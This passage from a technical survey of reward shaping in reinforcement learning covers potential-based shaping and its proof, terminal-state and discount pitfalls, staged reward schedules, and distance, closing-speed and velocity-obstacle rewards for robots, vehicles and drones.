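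The experiment also included a third reward that added a bonus for tightly filled bins. On the family of problems with the most room for improvement, the bonus cut the gap to the reference solution from 11.88% to 10.47%. But it biased the agent towards tight packings in problems where they don't help, and the researchers kept the plain reward of 1 per merge.

Detailed per-step rewards sometimes speed up learning without improving final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received rewards that depended on the direction and size of each movement, while the other received a fixed penalty of 1 at every step. Both received 100 for reaching the target. Over five training runs, the agent with the fixed penalty learned more slowly but reached the same performance by the end.

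How much frequent rewards help depends on how often the agent already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models to solve puzzles by comparing several attempts at each puzzle. Rewarding only success was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve before this training, but it gave little signal on two harder puzzles, which the model almost never solved. As an illustration, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success to learn from in a group of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 8%.

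The length of the task matters too. *ERA* (2025) trained a vision-language model to control a robot and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. On long household tasks, the model succeeded 46% of the time when trained on outcomes alone. Adding rewards for completing subgoals raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding rewards for good behaviour along the way raised it by 1. Adding both raised it to 60%, much more than the sum of the separate gains. The effect was much smaller on short manipulation tasks, some of which take only four or five steps. *ERA* suggests that credit is easier to assign over so few steps, which fits Randløv's account, though the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

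None of these results shows that the agents became safer. *NormGym* offers a more direct test, because it kept penalties for collisions and norm violations in both conditions and varied only the navigation reward. The agents had to reach up to two goals, with half a point of task success for each. The benchmark also reports a combined score called joint success. It tested two kinds of neural network, a plain one (MLP) and a convolutional one (CNN), on layouts from training and on new ones:

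| Measure | Network | Reward for goals only | Progress reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, training layouts | MLP | 10.7% | 39.0% |
| Task success, training layouts | CNN | 16.0% | 54.7% |
| Task success, new layouts | MLP | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| Task success, new layouts | CNN | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Joint success, new layouts | MLP | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Joint success, new layouts | CNN | 2.0% | 2.0% |

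The progress reward helped agents reach far more goals, even in layouts they had never seen, but it did not improve joint success in those layouts. Judged by task success alone, it would have looked like a clear improvement.

### Changing the reward during training

If some rewards help early and others get in the way, a designer can introduce them in stages. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, start from the observation that penalties for energy use or jerky movement can stop a robot from ever learning its task. A robot that stands still uses no energy. They split the reward into two parts:

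reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

Training begins with w at zero. When the task reward stops improving, the algorithm raises w to its final value. It stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience and keep learning from it.

Staged training raised the success rate of a mobile robot to 65.8%, from 52.4% for agents trained on the full reward from the start. On four manipulation tasks with a final w of 0.25, success rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. Both groups succeeded less often with larger weights, but the staged agents stayed ahead. The staged agents earned a lower total reward than the others in some tasks. Freitag and colleagues explain that this happened mostly where agents were collecting the behaviour reward without learning the task.

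The task reward could already include per-step guidance, and the schedule didn't include the mobile robot's terminal reward. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of delaying the behaviour terms, but doesn't test a switch from terminal to per-step rewards.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) did test that switch in *From Sparse to Dense*. They compared four schedules: a reward only at the goal, the goal reward plus a distance-based reward throughout, and a switch from one to the other in each direction. In complex robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, starting with the goal reward alone and adding the distance reward later gave higher success rates and needed less experience. The distance reward was potential-based, so the switch didn't change which policies were best.

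Park and colleagues credit the early period of free exploration. They compare it to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had first explored a maze without food did better than the others once food appeared. Both groups begin with a simpler reward and more freedom to explore, but Freitag and colleagues guide the agent towards the goal from the start, while Park and colleagues withhold that guidance at first. Neither result shows when to introduce a collision penalty. If the designer postpones it along with the other behaviour terms, the agent has little reason to avoid crashing during the first stage and may have to unlearn a dangerous route later.

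*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) gives the two kinds of reward to different agents. A teacher car trains on detailed per-step rewards computed from the simulator's internal data, and a student then learns with the teacher's help but receives only a terminal reward. In the overtaking task, the teacher receives each bonus of 200 only once, so it can't fall back and overtake again to collect more, and every collision subtracts 500. In the lane-following task, the student receives 1 for ending within two metres of the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. The student has no progress reward to exploit, but it scores 0 both for crashing and for stopping safely short of the goal, so any extra caution about crashing must come from the teacher.

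## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A proximity reward can keep a robot from ever finishing its task, and a step cost can push it onto a riskier route. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to guide an agent at every step without side effects of this kind. The designer assigns each state a number, the potential Φ, which is higher for more promising states. On each step, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

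γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Moving to a clearly more promising state gives the agent a positive reward, and moving back gives a negative reward of about the same size. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they would not have taught it to ride the simulated bicycle in circles.

### The theorem and a short proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that every policy that is best with such a reward is also best without it, and vice versa. The proof needs only a sum. Let s₀ be the starting state and sₙ the state after step n. A reward on step n has weight γⁿ⁻¹ in the return, so the shaping reward on that step contributes

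γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)

The positive part of each contribution cancels the negative part of the next one. For three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After N steps, only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the agent is in the starting state before it acts. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero if the potential is zero where the episode ends. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

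The original proof instead starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action in terms of the next reward and the value of the best action after it, and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. Klassen adds in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the same shift applies to every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy whose expected return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping.

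### Other rewards are safe only in some environments

The 1999 paper also contains a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For each such reward, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy, but it may do no harm in the environment the designer cares about.

For example, without discounting, a step cost of 0.01 lowers the value of the robot's direct route from 9.90 to 9.80 and that of the detour from 10 to 9.86, so the detour is still best. If the detour took 25 steps instead of 14, the same cost would lower its value to 9.75, and the robot would switch to the direct route. A designer can therefore use this step cost safely only if they know the length of the detour.

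The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might take the agent from any state to any other. Real designers know more, for example that a robot can't jump across a room, but *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this kind of knowledge often doesn't make other added rewards safe. The paper covers a designer who knows that some transitions are impossible but little else, such as someone who knows that the task is a grid world but not where its walls are. If the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next, bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe in every environment the designer can't rule out.

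### Shaping as a set of first guesses

Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on such an algorithm as changing its initial Q-values. If one learner receives the shaping rewards, and another receives none but starts with its Q-values in each state higher by Φ(s), both make the same updates to their Q-values when they go through identical experiences.

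For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99, and the robot moves from six metres away to five without any ordinary reward. The shaped learner starts with Q-values of zero and receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05, so its estimate was 1.05 too low. The unshaped learner starts with Q-values equal to the potential, which are −6 at six metres and −5 at five. Its target for the first state is 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95, which is also 1.05 above its estimate.

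The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Wiewiora notes that almost all methods in use meet this condition.

This gives an intuitive reason for the theorem, because an agent with enough experience corrects its first guesses, whatever they were. It also shows how shaping can slow learning. In tasks where an agent must reach a goal, guesses that are too low can make the time to reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Guesses that are too high avoid this when actions have predictable results. Wiewiora therefore advises choosing the potential carefully, and suggests that a designer who keeps Q-values in a table set the initial guesses there instead of using shaping. Shaping remains useful partly because a neural network has no such table.

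### What the last step pays

The proof requires a potential of zero at every terminal state, including crashes. This produces some odd-looking rewards. Suppose the robot in the running example starts ten metres from its goal, moves one metre per step and crashes on step 5. The table gives its shaping rewards for two potentials that differ only by a constant:

| Step | Distance to goal | Φ = −distance | Φ = 10 − distance |
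|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9 → 8 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 → 7 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 7 → 6 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 6 → crash | 6.00 | −4.00 |
| Discounted total | | 10.00 | 0.00 |

With Φ = −distance, the shaping reward for the crash step is +6, several times as much as for any step towards the goal. But the shaping rewards total 10 in every finished episode from the same start, whether the robot crashes, arrives directly or takes the detour. The expected return therefore rises by 10 for both routes, from 9.04 to 19.04 for the direct route and from 8.78 to 18.78 for the detour. In Wiewiora's terms, the robot began with a guess of −6 for a state six metres from the goal, and a crash is worth 0 under the original reward, which is 6 more than that guess.

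Keeping the ordinary potential at the crash would remove the +6, but it would also change the task. If the robot crashes five metres from the goal, the terminal potential is then −5, and the shaping reward for the last step is 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05, like that for any other step forward. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) has the same effect as a terminal reward of γΦ(s_N), so it adds a penalty of 4.95 for crashing there and a larger one for crashing further away. With Φ = 10 − distance, it instead adds a reward of 4.95 for the same crash.

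Progress rewards often contain a hidden terminal reward of this kind. Martínez and colleagues' wheeled robot could offset its collision penalty of 15 by first driving six metres closer to the goal. If the potential had been set to zero at the collision, the shaping rewards would have added up to the same total wherever the robot crashed, and the collision would have reduced its return by the full 15.

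*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first goal adds 1,000γ and entering the second adds 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first goal, which has no reward, whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final step to zero, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the two goals can differ in the same way. Instead, the potential at the end of the episode must be zero. When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping normally preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, but a non-zero potential at the end can add a new one.

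Grześ also sets the potential to zero when a time limit cuts an episode off. This is correct only for an algorithm that assigns zero value to whatever would have followed. An algorithm that bootstraps should keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off, because its estimate of the future already has Φ subtracted from it. With Φ = −distance, setting the potential to zero would give the robot an unearned 2.97 when the limit stops it three metres from the goal, and more if it is further away.

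### Progress rewards without the discount factor

Many designers leave γ out and pay Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is the ordinary progress reward when Φ is minus the distance. A little algebra separates it into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a small reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential. With Φ = −distance, this reward is the small distance penalty mentioned earlier, which encourages the robot to get close to the goal quickly and discourages routes that temporarily lead away from it.

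This can be enough to make a robot choose the more dangerous route. Suppose we raise the discount factor to 0.998, at which the robot slightly prefers the detour. Suppose also that the detour starts with two steps away from the goal, and that a crash on the direct route happens five metres short of the goal.

| Added reward | Direct route | Detour | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.723 | 9.743 | Detour |
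| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), zero at every ending | 19.723 | 19.743 | Detour |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the actual distance at every ending | 19.584 | 19.567 | Direct |

The undiscounted version includes a hidden penalty for the crash, which favours the detour, but the distance penalty outweighs it. The margins are narrow here because the original reward barely distinguishes the two routes. If the original reward differed clearly between them, a progress reward of this size would not change which route is best.

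### Shaping under a safety constraint

In a constrained problem, shaping the reward does not change the costs, so the same policies satisfy the limit. It changes the expected return of each of those policies by the same constant, so the best permitted policy stays the same. When the limit allowed a crash on one trip in a thousand, the robot's best permitted policy took the direct route one time in ten and had an expected return of 8.80. With Φ = −distance, its expected return is 18.80, and it is still the best permitted policy.

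*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states as a corollary that, under its own shaping method, the best policy for the shaped problem is also a best policy for the original one. The method builds a potential from the target and comfort requirements, weighted by importance, and leaves the safety requirements as constraints. The general case follows from the sum above, which holds for every policy. A proof that covered only the unconstrained best policy wouldn't be enough, since that policy may break the limit.

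The argument also applies to stricter limits, such as a cap on the probability of ever crashing, because these too depend only on what the agent does. It doesn't cover shaping the cost itself, because that shifts the total the designer wants to limit.

However, shaping can't make an unsafe best policy safe. At the original discount factor and without a constraint, the robot's best policy is still to take the direct route, even if the potential is low near hazards. Hao's robot arm kept a wider distance from the pillars because it lost reward on every step it spent near them. If Hao had converted this penalty into a potential, the arm would have lost reward when it entered the danger zone and regained it when it left, so the total would not have depended on how closely it passed. The penalty might still have steered the arm away from the pillars early in training, but the best policy would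 have passed as close to them as it did without the penalty.

### Why a constant in the potential matters

The theorem describes the best policy, but training often stops well short of it. For example, adding a constant to the potential doesn't affect the theorem, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can determine whether an agent learns at all.

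With the ideal potential, which is the best return obtainable from each state, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns a negative one. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose Q-values started at zero quickly learned the route to the goal. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. If the initial Q-values are too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out. If they are too low, the agent may settle on whichever poor action it tried first.

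Designers can't easily choose the initial Q-values of a neural network, but they can add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This lowers the shaping reward by (1 − γ)c on an ordinary step and by c on the last step. In the robot crash table, adding 10 lowered the ordinary rewards by 0.1 and changed the reward for crashing from +6 to −4. The total for an episode changes only by a constant, but an agent that has just begun to learn reacts to individual rewards.

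Müller and Kudenko tested different constants with a deep learning algorithm on two standard tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the episode ends if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the episode ends when it reaches the top. Constants that raised the reward on ordinary steps kept Cart Pole scores close to zero. In Mountain Car, raising that reward by 1 gave the best and most reliable results.

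Müller and Kudenko attribute the Mountain Car result to the constant cancelling the task's penalty of 1 per step. How each task ends probably matters too. With their discount factor of 0.99, raising the reward on ordinary steps by 1 requires subtracting 100 from the potential, which also raises the reward on the last step by 100. The agent receives this extra 100 for reaching the top in Mountain Car, but would receive it for dropping the pole in Cart Pole.

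The same problem appeared on a grid where the agent received a reward of −1 on every step and, in theory, the potential should have been strongly negative. The agent learned the task quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a place where the time limit had once cut off an episode, because the cut-off had produced a large positive shaping reward.

For a task that can end in success or failure, their conditions imply a rule for choosing the potential. If the Q-values start at zero and the only ordinary reward is at the goal, the potential should lie between zero and the goal reward in every state from which the episode can end. The agent then receives a negative reward on the last step if it crashes and a positive one if it reaches the goal. For the robot, 10 − distance satisfies this rule within ten metres of the goal, while −distance violates it everywhere.

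Even with a good constant, small movements can earn a shaping reward with the wrong sign. With a potential of 4 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has to raise the potential by more than 0.04 in one step to earn a positive shaping reward. A robot that drives at one metre per second and chooses an action 100 times a second advances only one centimetre per step. If Φ = 10 − distance and the robot is six metres from the goal, a step forward earns a shaping reward of −0.03. If the potential is negative, small retreats earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward no longer depends on the state.

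### A running humanoid

Robots that act many times a second are the most likely to run into this problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward designs on a simulated MIT Humanoid, which acted 100 times a second and had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The first design had only the baseline rewards, mainly for following the commands and moving smoothly. The second added direct rewards for an upright posture, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The third instead used those three quantities as potentials for shaping.

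Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula and kept the learning algorithm's discount factor at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up strict policy invariance. By the decomposition above, their robot in effect received potential-based shaping plus direct rewards for posture, height and symmetry, at 1% of their weight in the potential.

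Over ten runs of each design, shaping with potentials only slightly improved learning speed and final performance. Results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946 compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline. The larger benefit was that potentials made the reward weights easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. Heavily weighted direct rewards led the robot to put perfect posture ahead of running.

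Although the two designs use the same information, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres with potentials. This difference would be expected from the theorem, since a potential helps the robot find good behaviour but gives it little reason to stay at a particular height.

Robots trained with the baseline design ran with their legs turned inward, and their runs often ended early in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Exact potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, so unless the small direct component was responsible for the correction, the baseline training had settled on a policy worse than the best one. Shaping can thus make a trained robot more reliable even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee this benefit, so a designer has to measure it.

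### Potentials that change during training

The theorem of 1999 assumes a fixed potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, Φ(s, t). The shaping reward on step n becomes

γΦ(sₙ, n) − Φ(sₙ₋₁, n − 1)

The terms still cancel, because when the agent leaves a state it loses the same potential it gained on arriving. If software updates the potential between arrival and departure, say from 4 to 5, the agent loses 1 more than it gained, and the total depends on when the updates happen and where the agent is at the time.

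Once the potential changes, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values no longer holds, even if the shaping is computed correctly. Müller and Kudenko also warn that Q-values learned under an old potential may be too high or too low for the new one, and they leave the remedy to future work. In algorithms that reuse stored experience, the stored rewards may also contain shaping from an outdated potential. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience among the parts of modern training systems where designers need to check whether the guarantee still applies. One precaution is to store the ordinary reward separately and recompute the shaping whenever the algorithm reuses a step.

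Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that converts any reward a designer chooses into potential form by learning a suitable potential during training. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. As a simpler safeguard, they proposed adding the extra reward directly and shrinking it to zero by the end of training.

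### Two shaping methods under a safety rule

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports a small test of shaping in an agent with a safety filter. The method trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations, and the backup takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. The test used a slippery 15-by-15 grid and a safety rule that depends on earlier events in the episode, which a 22-state machine tracks. Goodall and Belardinelli shaped the cost of violations but not the task reward.

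The first method gave each state of the machine a potential based on how close it was to a violation, so moving closer raised the cost. This made learning somewhat unstable, and the agent settled on a worse policy. The second method based the potential on the number of transitions needed to return to the machine's starting state, which encouraged the agent to return quickly. Learning was more stable with this method, and the agent reached the best result.

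The difference was larger for a simpler algorithm, which subtracts a weighted penalty for violations from the reward. With the first method, this algorithm learned a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward, while the second method improved both safety and task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that small changes to the cost can upset the balance between reward and penalty in algorithms of this type.

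Neither method fully meets the theorem's conditions. RECREG's backup policy doesn't discount costs before a violation, but the shaping formula contains the discount factor, so the terms don't cancel exactly. The second method also assigns an infinite potential to violations, but the theorem requires potentials to be bounded, and to be zero at a violation that ends the episode. As written, the infinite potential amounts to an extra penalty for violations, so the method that worked may have worked partly because it changed the objective. The test covered only one grid and two algorithms, which is too few to settle the question.

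## Distance, direction and closing speed as reward signals

Potentials, progress rewards and proximity penalties are all calculated from a number that describes the agent's situation. For robots and vehicles, that number is nearly always geometric, and designers usually measure it relative to a goal, an obstacle or another vehicle. A spacecraft 20 metres from its target and approaching at 0.2 metres per second is in much the same situation wherever the two are. If the reward and the observations use relative position and velocity, the agent can apply what it learned in one place to another. Relative measurements also identify the goal when the target moves, which fixed coordinates can't do.

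### Deriving the main signals

Let P be the vector from the agent to the other object, and V the agent's velocity minus the object's velocity. The distance is d = |P|, and u = P/d is the unit vector along the line of sight. The bearing θ is the angle between the agent's forward direction and u.

Closing speed follows from distance. Since d² = P·P and P changes at the rate −V, differentiating both sides gives 2d × (rate of change of d) = −2P·V. The distance therefore shrinks at the rate

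closing speed = u·V

If the object stands still and the agent drives forwards at speed v, the closing speed is v·cos θ, the component of the agent's velocity towards the object. Over a short step of Δt seconds, the distance shrinks by about v·cos θ·Δt, so a per-step reward for velocity towards the goal is a progress reward in different units.

For a head-on approach, the time to collision is the remaining gap divided by the closing speed. For two round bodies whose radii add up to R, the exact time t solves |P − Vt| = R:

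t = [P·V − √((P·V)² − |V|²(d² − R²))] / |V|²

If the quantity under the root is negative, the bodies will miss each other at their present velocities. If P·V is negative, they are moving apart.

Time to collision does not account for how quickly the agent can brake. An agent that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres before stopping. It can therefore stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2ad), a limit that increases with d.

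Time to collision and required deceleration can give different estimates of danger. A robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 2 metres away has 2 seconds to collision, and so does a car moving at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away. To stop before impact, the robot has to brake at 0.25 metres per second squared and the car at 7.5, which is an emergency stop.

### When straight-line distance misleads

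Suppose a robot is in a dead end with its goal 2 metres beyond the wall in front of it. To reach it, the robot must back out 4 metres and drive around, 14 metres in all. A straight-line progress reward penalises the first 4 metres and returns the lost reward later. The total barely affects which policy is best, but an agent that hasn't yet found the way round learns only that backing out lowers its reward. A per-step distance penalty is worse, because the long way round can add up to a larger penalty than staying put, as in Plessen's example of the badly parked car.

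Path distance, the length of the shortest route around the obstacles, avoids both problems. A program with a map can compute it for every position by working outwards from the goal. The robot in the dead end starts at 14 metres, and each metre it drives along the route reduces the distance by one metre, even where the route leads away from the goal. For a robot that moves at constant speed and faces no other risks or costs, path distance also determines the best return still obtainable, so it can supply the ideal potential described earlier.

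Computing path distance requires a map, but the agent needs the reward only during training, when a simulator can provide the wall positions. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because each movement can change the shortest route. Rewarding progress along the shortest route can also bring the robot too close to obstacles, since the shortest route around a corner touches the corner. A designer should therefore enlarge the obstacles by the robot's radius plus a margin before computing the distance.

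A map distance still fails for a vehicle that can't move sideways. A car one metre to the side of its parking space has to drive much further than a metre to get in. For this reason, Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues dropped the distance reward in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025). Their simulated rover steers its front and rear wheels in opposite directions and can't turn on the spot. They placed most targets where the rover had to manoeuvre around an obstacle, often by moving away first.

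The rover earns −1 on each step until its centre is within 15 centimetres of the target, where it earns 1. Hindsight relabelling compensates for the lack of a reward for getting closer to the target. The reward does depend on distance to the obstacle, as each step within 5 centimetres of it earns −10. Leaving the workspace earns −100. Ignoring discounting, a shortcut past the obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than nine steps for each step inside the 5-centimetre zone.

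The rover reached 97% of the targets in the training set-up and 95% of newly sampled ones, compared with 29% and 24% for an existing reinforcement learning framework. The two frameworks differed in more than the reward, so the gap can't be attributed to straight-line distance alone. The results don't list collisions separately from other failures.

### A reward for moving at all

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept a directional reward and added one for motion as such. Their simulated car has to back and turn its way out of dead ends. It gains 500 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. On every step it also earns

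|v| + |ω| + v·cos θ

where ω is its turning rate in radians per second. The last term suits this task well. When the goal is behind the car and the car reverses, v and cos θ are both negative, so reversing towards the exit earns as much as driving towards it. Xiong and colleagues included the first two terms to discourage the car from freezing.

The published settings determine how much reward a car earns by circling. The top speed is 1 metre per second, the axles are 0.21 metres apart, and the wheels turn up to 0.645 radians, so the highest turning rate is tan(0.645)/0.21, or about 3.6 radians per second. A car circling at full speed earns an average of 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 per step, because v·cos θ averages to zero. A car driving straight at the exit earns only 2. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted total of 458. This is less than the goal reward, so a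 car right next to the exit does better to leave, but circling earns more if the exit is more than 16 steps of straight driving away.

The car can't spin on the spot, and in a narrow dead end a full circle would hit the walls, but the car can still rock back and forth in only 10 centimetres of space. Alternating one step forwards and one step back with the wheels fully turned earns the same 4.6 per step, because the first two terms ignore the sign of the motion. The limit of 500 steps per episode hardly lowers the value of rocking.

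The reward function therefore doesn't prevent spinning or rocking, yet the trained car escaped in 72% of its test runs, taking 68 steps on average when it succeeded. Training may have kept the car from learning to exploit the loophole. Xiong and colleagues describe an optional warm start from recorded drives, and they made the layouts harder only once the car reached its goal in 60% of episodes. They blame the failures on choosing a turning direction too early and on long sequences of reversals, but don't say how many failed runs ended with the car still moving. Removing |ω| would be a simple precaution, because rocking would then be worth about 100, while the goal reward alone is worth 255 to a car 68 steps from escaping.

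### Same distance, different danger

A distance reward has a more basic gap. Consider three robots, each 2 metres from a docking plate and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared:

| | Approaching at 1 m/s | Approaching at 3 m/s | Passing sideways at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Closing speed | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 0 |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 0.67 s | None |
| Stopping distance | 0.5 m | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
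| Progress over the next 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | About 0 |
| Result of full braking | Stops 1.5 m short | Hits at 2.2 m/s | No collision |

A proximity reward gives all three robots the same reward. A progress reward is highest for the second robot, which can no longer avoid a crash. Speed alone doesn't identify the danger either, since the third robot is as fast as the second but in no danger of crashing.

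The docking rewards described earlier deal with this at the last moment, by counting a fast arrival as a crash. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, also set a speed limit for the whole approach. At a distance of d metres, the limit in metres per second is

0.2 + 0.00205 × (d − 10)

The spacecraft's speed limit falls from 0.38 metres per second at 100 metres away to 0.2 at the docking radius of 10 metres. With the stronger of the two thruster settings, it could stop from 0.38 metres per second in less than a metre, so the limit is far stricter than braking requires. Hamilton and colleagues chose these values because they relate to the paths a spacecraft follows naturally in orbit.

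On each one-second step, the agent loses 0.01 for every metre per second above the limit. It also loses 0.01 per step for time, which works against the limit. At speed v, and with a limit of L, the two penalties together cost

0.01 × (1 + v − L)/v per metre travelled

Without discounting, this penalty per metre falls as v rises whenever L is below 1, which is true out to about 400 metres. At 100 metres, it is 0.026 at the speed limit and 0.018 at twice the limit. The fuel penalty is too small to make much difference. The agent therefore earns more reward by speeding for most of the trip and braking at the end to avoid the penalty of 1 for crashing. For speeding to lower the reward throughout the approach, the weight on excess speed would have to be above 0.05, five times its actual value.

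### Making a catch worth less at high speed

Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, put closing speed into the terminal reward instead. One small drone chases another and captures it by coming within 10 centimetres. The capture bonus is

10 × exp(−3 × max(0, closing speed − 1.5))

with speeds in metres per second. Below 1.5 the pursuer receives the full bonus, and above that the bonus halves with every additional 0.23.

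| Closing speed at capture (m/s) | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 10 |
| 1.75 | 4.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 |

Their simulation lets the drones pass through each other, so only this factor represents the harm of a hard impact during training. It leaves the pursuer free to fly fast until the end. Suppose the pursuer is about to make contact at 2.0 metres per second but could instead slow down and capture the evader a second later. With their discount factor of 0.998 and 50 steps per second, the later capture would be worth 9.0. Slowing down is then better if the chance of still catching the evader is above about 25%. Below that, ramming the evader earns more, because a violent capture never earns less than zero.

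In 24 captures with real drones, the median closing speed at capture was 0.73 metres per second and the maximum was 1.68. Pursuers flew at up to 4.87 metres per second. The low closing speeds fit the formula's purpose, but Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained no pursuer without the speed factor, so they can't tell how much it contributed to them.

In *M2GRPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robotic sharks with a reward of 12 for a capture at any speed and a penalty of 0.35 per metre of distance at each step. The pursuers swim at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the evader at 0.3, so a speed factor in the capture reward would prevent little.

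In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the distance reward conditional on bearing. On each step, the pursuing drone receives 6 − d, where d is its distance from the evader in metres, if the evader is within its 60-degree field of view and no more than 3 metres away. Otherwise it receives no distance reward. If it is closer than 1.2 metres, it also loses 100 × (1.2 − d). Moving a centimetre closer then adds 0.01 to the reward and 1 to the penalty, so the best place for the pursuer is 1.2 metres away with the evader in view. Hovering near the target is the desired behaviour here, though it would ruin a task that should end in arrival. In ten flights with real drones, there were no crashes and the evader was in view 64% of the time.

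### Rewarding velocities that avoid a collision

In a crowd, the agent needs to judge many closing speeds at once, and it can do this with velocity obstacles. The velocity obstacle for another robot is the set of agent velocities that will lead to a collision if that robot keeps its present velocity. A velocity is in this set when the formula for time to collision gives a positive value. If both robots swerve fully to avoid each other, they may overcorrect, so the reciprocal version assumes that each will make half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision.

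Han, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learned Distributed Multi-Robot Navigation with Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle Shaped Rewards*, based a per-step reward on this set. Each robot has a desired velocity, which points straight at its goal at full speed. Let Δ be the difference between actual and desired velocity, and t the expected time to the nearest collision in seconds:

| Condition | Reward |
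|---|---|
| Velocity outside the set, or t above 5 | 0.3 − Δ |
| Velocity inside the set, t above 0.1 | 0.3 − 1.2/(t + 0.2) |
| t at most 0.1 | −3.6/(t + 0.2) |

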